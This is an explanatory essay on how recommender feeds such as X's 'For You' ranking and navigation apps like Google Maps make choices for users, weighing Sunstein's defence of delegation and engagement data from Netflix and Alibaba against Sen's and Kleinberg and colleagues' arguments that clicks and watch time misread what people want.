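# How recommendation algorithms, social media feeds and navigation apps shape what people choose and want

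## How feeds, recommenders and navigation apps choose for people

A recommender system is software that predicts how a person will respond to each of many items and uses the predictions to choose which ones to show. Shops use recommender systems to suggest products, and music services use them to pick the next song. Social media companies use them to fill the feed, the continuous list of posts or videos that a user sees on opening the app. Navigation apps such as Google Maps similarly choose the route to a destination the user enters. These programs now make many small decisions that people used to make themselves, or with help from an editor, a shop assistant or a paper map.

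Delegation means leaving all or part of a decision to another person or a system. People have long delegated choices, as when diners let a waiter choose the wine. How much of the decision users keep varies widely between kinds of software.

A person using a video feed decides whether to open the app, whether to watch or skip each clip, and when to stop. The software selects which few of the millions of available clips they see, and in what order, without their having asked for anything in particular.

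A shopper who types "kettle" into an online shop decides for herself whether to buy one, but the system decides which of several hundred kettles fill the first screen and which toaster appears underneath. Similarly, once a listener has picked a song, a music service keeps choosing the next one until she skips. Many such systems start from the records of other customers and suggest what people with similar purchases or playlists went on to buy or play.

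A driver using a navigation app keeps more control than someone scrolling a feed. She names the destination and can rule out toll roads or motorways, and the app chooses only how to get there. She can also judge the result by whether she arrives in reasonable time. A feed has no destination, so it is much harder to judge whether it chose well.

### How a feed picks its posts

The fullest public description of a working feed comes from X, formerly Twitter. X (2026) described the stages of its "For You" feed in notes to the code it published in May. Users see this feed by default, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. On 13 August X added the working weights, the filters and the code that trains the ranking model, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times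 a like"). Before that release, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had called X's published code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August code fills in much of what was missing, but outsiders still cannot confirm that X's servers run exactly the published code.

**Gathering candidates.** The software builds a new feed for each request. It first looks up the accounts the user follows and her recent engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. It then collects recent posts from the accounts she follows, along with posts from everyone else. The second group is enormous, so the software needs a quick way to search it. One part of the model turns her history into a long list of numbers, and another part turns each post into a list of the same length.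 The software measures how similar the two lists are by multiplying them term by term and adding up the products, then keeps the posts with the highest totals.

Instagram also selects posts in stages. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a lightweight model picks roughly 700 posts, and the system then scores about 500 for relevance and orders them.

Before scoring posts, X's code removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, posts containing muted words, and posts more than 48 hours old.

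**Predicting responses.** A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, uses the user's engagement history to estimate how likely she is to respond to each surviving post in various ways. The May version covered fifteen actions. Four were negative (tapping "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post), and the rest were positive, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or lingering over the post. X says it has removed every hand-built feature from the system, so that the network learns what is relevant to a user from the sequence of her past actions.

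**Weighting and adding.** The software then turns the separate probabilities into one number:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (\text{weight}_i \times \text{predicted probability}_i)$$

Each *i* is one action. The probability is the model's estimate that this user will take that action on seeing this post, and the weight is the number of points the company assigns to that action. The score is therefore the expected total number of points from this user's actions on the post. Engagement ranking means ordering items by how much engagement each is predicted to get from a particular user.

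The weights a feed gives to likes and replies can determine which post appears first. Suppose a user is more likely to like a friend's photo but more likely to reply to a heated argument. If the feed gives replies enough weight, it will rank the argument above the photo.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, both weights 1 | Score, like 1 and reply 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
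| Argument | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.30 |

With equal weights the photo ranks first, 0.32 to 0.22, but weighting replies at 10 puts the argument first, 1.30 to 0.50, even though the user, the posts and the predictions about her are the same. The posts tie at 0.34 when a reply counts for twice as much as a like, and the argument ranks first at any higher weight.

X's August code used this ten-to-one ratio, with a weight of 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, which would give the argument a score of 0.65 and the photo 0.25. A repost had a weight of 1, a new follow 4, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. The negative weights were much larger: −31.2 for a block, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for a mute and −234 for a report. They can reverse the result again. For example, the photo would return to the top if the model gave the argument about a 1 in 100 chance of drawing a "not interested"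 tap and the photo no chance.

These weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. On average a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the typical report term in the sum is less than half the size of the typical like term, despite its much larger weight. People often misread the weights. Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by Business Insider, presented them as points per action, which would mean that one report cancels out 468 likes. Antipov reports that on 14 August, the day after releasing the weights, X had already added a note to the code to correct this interpretation.

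The company also changes the weights. By around the end of November, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had reached −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on each release of the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted, when the company first released ranking code in 2023, that frequent adjustment is normal across the industry. The institute ties such tuning to the sale of users' attention to advertisers.

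**Filtering and display.** X's code adjusts the raw scores before setting the order of posts. It halves the score multiplier for each further post by the same author, to a minimum of a quarter, and multiplies the score of any post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. Another step reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. A second round of filters then removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. Posts with certain safety labels stay visible to the author's followers but stop appearing to other users, which may explain why an author with a loyal audience can suddenly stop gaining new readers. The app then shows the remaining posts with advertisements between them.

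The platform then records whether the user likes, replies, lingers or scrolls on, and uses that record in two ways. The model draws on it to make predictions at her next visit, so her feed can change within minutes. More slowly, the company retrains the model on the behaviour of many users, which changes the predictions for everybody. According to Meta's *Explaining ranking*, if many people respond well to an Instagram post, that post or similar ones will appear higher in other people's feeds.

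This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations affect people's behaviour and that behaviour then trains the next recommendations. Its weakness is that a platform can observe how people respond to what it showed them, but learns very little about how they would have responded to everything else. If a woman would have loved a series on beekeeping but never came across it, the platform has no record of that.

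### How a navigation app finds a route

A route planner represents a map as a network in which each junction is a point and each stretch of road is a link between two points. Each link has a weight, which in the simplest case is the time it takes to drive. The best route is the chain of links from start to destination with the lowest total weight.

There are far too many possible routes to check one by one. The standard method, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start. At each step, it picks the remaining junction that is quickest to reach from the start, marks that time as final, and checks whether going through that junction gives a quicker way to any of its neighbours. No road takes less than zero time, so no route found later can beat a time already marked as final. The search ends when the time to the destination is final.

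Suppose a driver wants to get from home to the station. The ring road is 3 minutes from home, and the station is another 8 minutes from there. The bridge is 4 minutes from home, and the station is another 5 minutes from there. The search checks the ring road first and records a route of 11 minutes. It then checks the bridge, finds a route of 9 minutes, and replaces the earlier figure, so the app sends the driver over the bridge. If a crash then adds 6 minutes to the crossing, that route takes 15 minutes, and a new search sends the driver round the ring road instead.

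The hard part is estimating how long each stretch of road will take. Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts* lists the data the company uses: current speeds, calculated from pooled and anonymised Google Maps user data; past patterns for each road by hour and day of the week; information from local transport departments; and drivers' reports of crashes and roadworks. For a short trip, current conditions matter most. For a long one, Google uses live data for the nearby stretches and relies more on past patterns for the distant ones, since traffic there will have changed by the time the driver arrives.

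Past traffic patterns can also become outdated suddenly. When lockdowns cut traffic by up to half in early 2020, Google changed its models to favour patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

Drivers also care about things other than time. Plenty of people will accept an extra minute to avoid a narrow lane or a difficult right turn, but few would think to type that into an app. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to account for such preferences. Ordinary route planning uses known costs to find the best route, whereas this technique looks at the routes people actually took and infers the costs that would make those routes sensible choices. The paper reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality worldwide. Navigation apps, too, can therefore infer what people want from what they do, though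 within a much narrower space, because the driver has already said where she is going.

### What "what people want" can mean

People's behavior is only one kind of evidence about what they want, and the arguments over feeds require distinguishing three senses of "preference".

Suppose the woman on the train spends forty minutes most evenings watching strangers argue about local politics. Her revealed preference, the one an observer would infer from her behaviour, is for more arguments. On a survey about what she would like to see, she ticks "less politics", which is her stated preference. Later she looks back over a month of viewing. Most of the clips left her irritated and short of sleep, but two told her about a building plan for her own street, which she was glad to know about. Her reflective preference, what she wants after thinking it over with the relevant facts in view, is for local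 news without the shouting.

Her considered view matches neither her viewing nor her survey answer. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a platform can log billions of clicks and send out millions of questionnaires, but it cannot easily give each user time to reflect and all the relevant facts.

Autonomy means governing one's life by reasons and wants that one can accept as one's own, though philosophers disagree about what that requires. Delegation need not reduce it. Someone who lets an app choose her route so that she can think about her meeting is still running her own life. The doubtful cases are those where she doesn't know what she has delegated, would object if she knew, or judges the system by wants it helped shape.

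There are four competing views of how this software affects its users. Its defenders say it serves people well by finding things they value among millions of items they could never search themselves. Critics of engagement ranking reply that it wrongly treats what catches people's attention as what they would choose on reflection. A more radical criticism is that recommenders change what people want, so users may be satisfied only because the system has made them easier to satisfy. Some philosophers object to hidden influence and control even when users get exactly what they want.

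## The case that these systems serve their users

Defenders of recommender systems see them as a service, much like a librarian who knows the stock and remembers what each reader enjoyed. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is far more on offer than anyone can sort through.
2. People may reasonably leave the sorting to a tool.
3. What people then click, watch and buy is good evidence of what they want.
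4. They can stop using the tool whenever they like.
5. So the tool extends their choice, because it brings within reach things they would have chosen but would never have found.

Few people dispute that online services offer more than users can sort through themselves. Netflix offered about 7,000 films and series in the United States in October 2025 (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, 2025). A subscriber who spent ten seconds on each title would need more than 19 hours to get through them all, and large online shops and video platforms offer far more items.

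### Choosing not to choose

The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein gives the fullest defence of letting someone else do the sorting. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he argued that people often prefer not to decide because they are short of time and attention, or because they know that they lack information or are prone to bias. A worker who leaves her retirement plan to an institution she trusts has still made a choice, and she might gladly pay for the arrangement. Sunstein calls it a form of paternalism to override her wishes and insist, for her own good, that she pick the funds herself. Critics usually bring that charge against people who choose for others.

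Whether to delegate depends, for Sunstein, largely on the costs of decisions and the costs of errors. Roughly, delegation makes sense when

$$\text{cost of deciding} + \text{cost of own errors} > \text{cost of using the tool} + \text{cost of its errors}$$

A viewer who follows a poor film suggestion loses the ten minutes before she turns the film off, while browsing for a better one could easily take half an hour. When she chooses a mortgage, mistakes matter far more than the time spent searching, so she should delegate the choice only if she trusts the adviser's judgement above her own.

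The calculation changes when choosing has value in itself. Some people enjoy browsing in record shops and learn what they like by doing it. In the working-paper version of the article, Sunstein counts learning and the development of one's own preferences as reasons to choose actively. He also reports there that most people rejected "predictive shopping", in which sellers use records of past choices to choose for the customer. *Affording Choice*, Doerfler's review of Sunstein's later book on the subject, describes a possible future in which Amazon selects customers' toilet paper and Netflix selects their films unless they override the selection. Most recommenders don't go that far. A Netflix home page is a shortlist, and the viewer still has to press play, so people could reject predictive shopping and welcome recommendations without contradicting themselves.

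At a seminar described in The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, Sunstein favoured defaults tailored to each person, provided that their designers are informed, capable and trustworthy. In *Liberal AI* (2026) he extends the idea to "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose, and warns that self-interested actors could use them to exploit ignorance and bias. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even a well-behaved choice engine steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own. A defender can accept that description and still think the steering helps. The woman who never came across the beekeeping series would not have chosen it on her own, but steering her to it would be a favour if she agreed that it was. This fits Sunstein's own standard, which is that steering should leave choosers better off "as judged by themselves".

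Sunstein's model of good steering is the navigation device. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), he classes GPS as a nudge, meaning something that steers people but leaves them free to go their own way without a significant burden. "A GPS does not undermine human agency; it promotes it," he writes, because it helps drivers reach a place they have chosen. *On Freedom* (2019) extends this to health, money and relationships, where people with every legal freedom may still not know how to reach their goals.

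### What users gain

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) directly estimates the benefit of navigation apps by simulating traffic in Salt Lake City from 7 am to 7 pm on one day in December 2020. All the researchers worked at Google. They used location histories from users who had opted in and data from the city's traffic sensors to reconstruct the routes drivers took. They then simulated the day again with some of the cars, chosen at random, taking whichever route was fastest in current traffic when they set off. The number of rerouted cars matched the number of people who had asked Google Maps for directions.

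The routed drivers saved an average of 6.5 per cent of their travel time, or about 40 seconds on a ten-minute trip, and 1.7 per cent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Many had already been on the fastest route, and those whose route changed saved 12.5 per cent of their time and 3.4 per cent of their emissions.

The simulation may understate the time saved, because some drivers in the comparison run were probably using a navigation app already. Pandemic traffic was also light, and a detour saves more time when the main road is jammed. Simulated trip times typically differed from real ones by 17 per cent off-peak and 25 per cent at rush hour, much more than the saving itself, though some of that error should cancel out because the same simulator produced both runs. The averages cover only the routed drivers and leave out any harm to the people whose streets they drove through.

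An online shopping experiment that removed personalisation produced a more dramatic result. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) studied 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, which employed three of the five researchers. For a randomly chosen group, the home page stopped using personal data such as past browsing and purchases to choose recommendations. Those customers clicked on recommended products 75 per cent less often than the control group, and the value of their purchases was 81 per cent lower, according to a 2023 summary by USC Marshall, the business school where Sun taught. Small and unusual sellers lost the most.

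The 81 per cent fall may not reflect total purchases, because the summary does not specify whether it includes those made through the search bar. A customer who finds nothing on the home page can still search for a product. Some of the same researchers (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) wrote in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* that the relationship between recommendation and search was not well understood. The comparison also put the impersonal page at a disadvantage, because Alibaba's engineers had built the page around personal data. A company that had to do without such data would presumably design a better impersonal page.

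Netflix has published smaller numbers. Zielnicki and colleagues, all employed or paid by the company, built a statistical model of two million subscribers' viewing rather than switching personalisation off for anyone. They estimated that the chance of a subscriber watching anything on a given day would fall by 4 per cent with a basic version of the kind of algorithm Netflix used in 2015, by 12 per cent if everyone saw the same list of popular titles, and by 16 per cent with titles picked at random. To check the model, they ran a five-week experiment that showed certain kinds of title more often to some subscribers, with about a million people in each group. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead matched the results well (correlation 0.86). The researchers think the true losses would be larger, because subscribers would come to trust the recommendations less.

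A second Netflix study was a true experiment, though it tested newer recommendations against slightly older ones. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix at the time, followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender they started with, while the other received every improvement the company released. The second group watched for 0.37 per cent longer, which is about two extra minutes for someone who watches ten hours a week. They watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least 15 minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title was shorter, and the increase was the same at 30 and 45 minutes. They also gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up ratings. These effects are small, but they came from only two months of engineering. The average title suited the second group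 about as well as before, so the gain came from finding more things worth watching.

These results need more interpretation than the Salt Lake City figures. Most drivers want to arrive sooner, so saving them time is plainly a benefit. Clicks, purchases and time spent watching television are benefits only if people's behaviour shows what they want. Zielnicki and colleagues declined to make precise claims about the value to users for a related reason: recommendations can increase viewing in several ways, with different implications for viewers' welfare.

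They compared the chance that a subscriber watches a title recommended to her with the chance that an average subscriber watches it unprompted. About 51 per cent of the gap arose because the recommender picked people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and 7 per cent came from the general effect of putting a title on the screen. The remaining 42 per cent arose because the recommender found the people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect. The viewing data look the same whether such a person would love the film but had never heard of it or is simply easy to persuade.

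### Where the demand comes from

Platforms also answer critics who blame algorithms for what people watch and read by arguing that people already wanted it. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, made this case in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). In the passage that SmartCompany reprinted, he told users that their feed is "shaped heavily by your choices and actions" and consists mainly of posts from the friends, pages and groups they have chosen. In August 2026, a US judge similarly called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests, as Stanciuc reported in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (2026).

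On the demand-side account, a man who watches an hour of conspiracy videos every night was already looking for them, though critics suspect that a recommender led him there. On this account, he subscribes to the channels, searches for the presenters by name and opens the links his friends send, and the recommender only helps him find the videos faster. If that is right, switching off his recommendations should change his viewing very little, which researchers can test in the field. In the Netflix model, 84 per cent of viewing days would still occur with random recommendations. This is only loose support, because wanting to watch something after dinner is a much vaguer demand than wanting a particular conspiracy theory.

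Clegg's argument works best for a feed made up of accounts the user follows. X's software also gathers posts from accounts she has never followed, which she chose only in the sense that her earlier clicks resembled other people's. The argument also assumes a user who is rational and fully in charge, which a Tech Policy Press article calls a myth. And this year's subscriptions may result from last year's recommendations, in which case the demand is real but the recommender helped create it.

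Defenders answer that no one's tastes were ever free of outside influence. Friends lend books, editors choose front pages and shops put some goods at eye level. Sunstein points out that television viewers are more likely to watch channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, even though changing the channel takes almost no effort. He argues that it makes no sense to object to influence as such, since every shop, menu and website has to be laid out somehow.

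This answers anyone who wants choices free of all influence, but it doesn't show that a particular influence is harmless. A shop has to put something at eye level, and it still matters whether that is fruit or cigarettes. Sunstein would agree, since he warns in the same essay against judging nudges in the abstract. But a reviewer of *On Freedom*, excerpted by Book Marks, complains that he has no larger theory of how people come by their desires, and The Nation's *Navigating Freedom With Cass Sunstein* notes that the navigation app Waze will help a driver fulfil a misguided desire as readily as a good one. That seems fair for a route planner, which leaves the choice of destination to the driver, but it is harder to accept for a system that may have helped shape the desire.

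### Does behaviour show what people want?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that it was a "basic assumption" that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Fortune, 2026). He was testifying in a trial over harm to young users. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal milestones in which daily use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, and Zuckerberg then called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, according to the Daily Journal. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he conceded that time spent had once been a major goal but said that other measures had replaced it from about 2017 (Fortune, March 2026).

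Zuckerberg assumes that people use valuable things more. Even if this is true, it does not show that the things people use more are valuable, which is closer to what a platform must assume when it treats use as evidence of value. People also return to things because they are habitual, upsetting or hard to put down. A log of time spent does not distinguish forty-six minutes of messages from friends from forty-six minutes of strangers arguing.

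The best reply is to look at more kinds of behaviour over a longer time. Zuckerberg told the jury that a product bad for people might gain some of their time at first but would eventually lose them. Netflix uses plays and ratings as stand-ins for whether members will keep subscribing, and paying month after month is better evidence that someone values the service than a single click. In Netflix's experiment, subscribers also stayed with more titles for 45 minutes and gave more thumbs-up ratings, which makes it less likely that the improved recommender was just tricking people into pressing play.

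Defenders can add that the alternatives to ranking by behaviour also have faults. A user who ticks "less politics" on a survey may be reporting what she thinks she ought to want. A company that ignores what she watches and shows her what it believes is good for her is open to Sunstein's charge of paternalism. This is a strong argument against ignoring behaviour altogether, but it doesn't justify ranking a feed by behaviour alone when the company could also ask her what she wants.

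### Are people free to leave?

A driver can ignore her navigation app at any junction, and it will work out a new route. Leaving Netflix takes a little more effort, but a subscriber who cancels can watch films elsewhere, and her friends don't have to switch with her. Continued use of either service is therefore reasonable evidence that people think it is worth having.

The claim that these systems serve their users is hardest to defend for social media. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, rejected the idea of clinical addiction to social media when testifying at the Los Angeles trial (Ortutay, 2026). Even if he is right, a healthy person can still scroll until one in the morning after meaning to stop at eleven. Sunstein, whose work supplies much of the case for delegation, lists self-control problems among the obstacles to freedom in *On Freedom*, because people make decisions today that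 leave them worse off tomorrow. Defenders can fairly reply that people also overdo biscuits and detective novels, and few would say that the baker or the novelist has failed to serve them. Occasional lapses do not make a product worthless, but the last hour of an evening's scrolling is weaker evidence of what someone wants than the first ten minutes.

Other people can also make it hard to leave an app. Suppose each student in a class would rate her social life at 10 if everyone used the app, 4 if she alone quit, and 12 if nobody used it. Every student stays because 10 is better than 4, though all of them would be happier if the app did not exist. Their staying shows only that leaving alone would be worse. A defender could correctly answer that the students' friends keep them there, not the recommender, but then their staying is no evidence that they like what the recommender shows them.

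## The case that engagement ranking misreads what people want

Critics of engagement ranking say that clicks and watch time are poor evidence of what a user values. On this view, a feed could fail her even if she could leave it without losing touch with anyone and nothing in it ever changed what she wanted. The criticism is about measurement, so it would apply to a charity's platform as much as to one that sells advertising.

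### Sen's objection to inferring preferences from choices

Economists were arguing about whether choices reveal what people want long before platforms ranked feeds. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains that the theory of revealed preference starts from choice and treats a person's preferences as a formal summary of what she chooses. Economists who use the theory need not ask why she made those choices. They require only that her choices be consistent. For example, if she takes tea when coffee is available, she must not take coffee on another day when tea is available.

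The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked this way of thinking in a 1977 essay, "Rational Fools". He complained that economists give each person a single ranking of the alternatives and expect it to cover her interests, her welfare, her idea of what ought to be done and her actual behaviour. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

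One of Sen's examples is a guest who would happily take an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one on the table. By the economists' rule he is inconsistent, since he prefers an apple to no apple on one occasion and the reverse on the other. But both choices follow from wanting an apple and not wanting to look greedy. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or values. Similarly, if a user "likes" her cousin's poem because the cousin will notice if she doesn't, the like is better evidence of her politeness than of her taste in poetry.

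In a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels ill on hearing about torture has sympathy, while someone who feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it has commitment. Because of commitment, people may choose things that don't make them better off. A nurse might spend her evenings correcting false claims about vaccines, though she would much rather be doing something else. X's feed gives replies so much weight that the posts she most dislikes can rise to the top.

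Some economists defend the theory by counting concern for others as part of a person's own satisfaction. On this view, a nurse must enjoy having done her duty, or she wouldn't do it. Sen replies that people often act simply because they think they should. Even if the economists were right, a platform would still have a problem, because someone who is glad to have corrected a falsehood doesn't necessarily gain from seeing twenty more.

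False beliefs can also cause a gap between what people click and what they want, as Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* points out. A woman who opens "Council to close primary school" because she wrongly thinks it is about her own town has shown what she expected to find. If she leaves within seconds, data on the length of her visit would help correct for the mistaken click, but the mistake is harder to correct for if she stays.

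### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of those cases in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In the model, the platform aims only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

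In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, two "selves" share control of a user as she watches one item after another. The impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, taking the impulsive self's habits into account. The researchers measure benefit entirely from the deliberate self's point of view.

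The model needs four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

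Her session has two stretches. During the first she still wants to watch. She has a chance of 1 − *q* of losing interest after each item, so this stretch lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Each item brings a net benefit of *v* − *W*. In the second stretch she has had enough but keeps watching for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. The chance of one unwanted item is *p*, of a second *p*², and so on, which adds up to an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Each of them costs her *W*, the value of what she could have been doing. Therefore:

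$$\text{average items watched} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{average net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Raising *p* alone makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. If the benefit would fall below zero, her deliberate self foresees this and she stays away.

Suppose a woman watches one-minute clips in bed when she could be reading a novel. A minute with the novel is worth 1, a clip is worth 3 while she is interested, and after each clip there is an even chance that she wants another. With no impulsive pull, she watches two clips on average and gains 4. The platform then tries three different changes to her feed:

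| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Clips watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Clips that stay interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| One recipe spread over several clips | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Clips that are harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Each of the three changes raises her viewing from two clips to five, so the platform records them as equal successes. Only the longer-lasting interest makes her better off. When the clips are harder to put down, she still gains 4 from the two she wanted, but then loses 3 by watching three more that she didn't want.

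If the platform increases the pull further, to *p* = 0.8, she watches six clips and gains nothing. Beyond that point she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises watch time leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until she suddenly quit.

Zuckerberg argues that a product that is bad for people will eventually lose them. This holds in the model, because the woman leaves once the feed makes her worse off than the novel would. But the platform can remove almost all of the feed's advantage over the novel before she leaves, so her continued use shows only that the feed is at least as good for her as the novel.

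Impulsive pull isn't always bad, since more gripping clips may also be better. If each clip in the example were worth 3 + 2*p* instead of 3, so that its value rose with its pull, her benefit would rise from 4 to a peak of 5 at *p* = 0.5. It would then fall to zero at about *p* = 0.88, when she would be watching between nine and ten clips.

Offering more choice can have a similar double effect. In an extended version of the model, the user picks her next video from several thumbnails. More thumbnails give the deliberate self a better best option, but they are also more likely to tempt the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of tempting it, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 67 per cent. The number of options that maximises watch time therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although the researchers found an exception.

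Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in the basic model, the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like the recipe. Where no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement will come close to maximising benefit. They call very moreish content junk food and the other kind salad. Their mathematics cannot determine how much of a real feed is junk food and how much is salad, which is a question for the experiments that compare feeds with what users say they want.

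### Why better prediction does not help

A system that predicted the woman's behaviour perfectly would predict five clips for each of the three changes, so it would have no basis for choosing the one worth 10 to her over the one worth 1. If the platform added the feed with *p* = 0.8, the system would choose that feed because it leads to six clips. A less accurate system might do her less harm by failing to find the compulsive clips.

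Researchers can easily miss this problem, because they usually test recommenders by checking predictions against behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) observes that standard accuracy measures treat what users do as the ground truth for their satisfaction. By that test, a recommender that correctly predicts every choice gets a perfect score, even if those choices leave users dissatisfied. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) criticises the field for assuming that preferences are stable, when they are noisy and depend on context. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* that more accurate predictions about people do not automatically lead to better outcomes for them.

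Ranking a feed purely for the user's benefit doesn't solve the problem either. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an independent browser add-on that re-ranks a feed with only that aim. If it can use only the user's past activity, it too must favour whatever she engages with most.

### What other data could show

The most direct remedy is to ask users how satisfied they are. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to find out what kind of content a platform has. The platform can keep ranking by behaviour where satisfaction rises with engagement, but should rely on behaviour less where satisfaction falls as engagement rises.

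A survey after each session could also distinguish between feeds with identical viewing figures. With the clips that stay interesting, longer sessions are always better for the woman, who gains 6 from a session of three clips and 20 from one of ten. With the clips that are harder to put down, the average benefit in the model is 2.2 for three clips, 1.7 for five and −1.5 for ten. Satisfaction that rises and then falls as sessions lengthen suggests that the content is valuable but very moreish.

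A platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. The woman wanted two clips and watched five. The gap of three equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so the platform can infer that *p* is 0.75. Aiming for no regret at all would be a mistake, though, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret, and because in the case where gripping clips are also better, the woman gains most when she overstays by one clip on average.

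Decisions to return or quit are informative because people differ in what else they could be doing. With the original feed, the woman would quit the app only if a minute of her novel were worth more than 3. With the clips that are harder to put down, that threshold falls to 1.2. So as a feed becomes more compulsive, people with better alternatives leave and the rest stay longer. A company that measures only the length of visits will mistake this for an improvement, but it can spot the trouble by also counting visitors. Similarly, if many people leave when a "take a break" message interrupts them, impulse was probably keeping them there.

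Return visits are good evidence only if people forecast their own behaviour well. In the model, the deliberate self forecasts accurately, at least on average. But a real person may open the app every night expecting to watch two clips, forget that she watched five the night before, and keep coming back even though it leaves her worse off. The model also leaves out habit, which could make someone who watches tonight more likely to watch tomorrow.

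### Whether satisfying preferences justifies a recommender

Kleinberg and colleagues know what they want to measure and ask how a platform could measure it better. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) doubt that most recommender researchers know what they are trying to measure.

Khosrowi and Beck start from the usual description of a recommender as a system that estimates a user's preferences and then recommends items that are good for her. They point out that this description is also a moral defence, since it justifies the system by its effects on people's welfare and measures welfare by satisfied preferences. But they argue that researchers in the field have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. Most therefore lack an explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and gesture instead at outdated economic theories that decades of behavioural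 science and philosophy have contradicted. Several connected problems also make it doubtful that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter. Khosrowi and Beck conclude that the usual justification is badly underdeveloped and defective, and they sketch a research programme for developing a sounder one.

The missing theory affects how engineers judge whether the system worked. When the woman watches five clips after wanting two, an engineer who equates preference with choice will count five successes. A colleague who accepts the same viewing record but equates preference with what she would endorse the next morning will count two successes and three failures.

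A company that judges its feed by clicks has no check comparable to a patient telling her doctor that her headache has gone. Defenders might argue that useful things often come before the theory that explains them, and doctors did prescribe aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they could rely on those reports from patients. A better defense of recommenders might rest on the user's permission instead of her welfare, since on Sunstein's view of delegation she can reasonably hand over a choice. But she would need to know roughly what she had agreed to, and she could hardly guess how her feed weighs a reply against a like.

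### Asking people instead of watching them

*Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, who say platforms should ask people what they want as well as watch what they do, and should use models that separate motives, behaviour and outcomes. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes how companies could use social scientists' methods to measure those outcomes.

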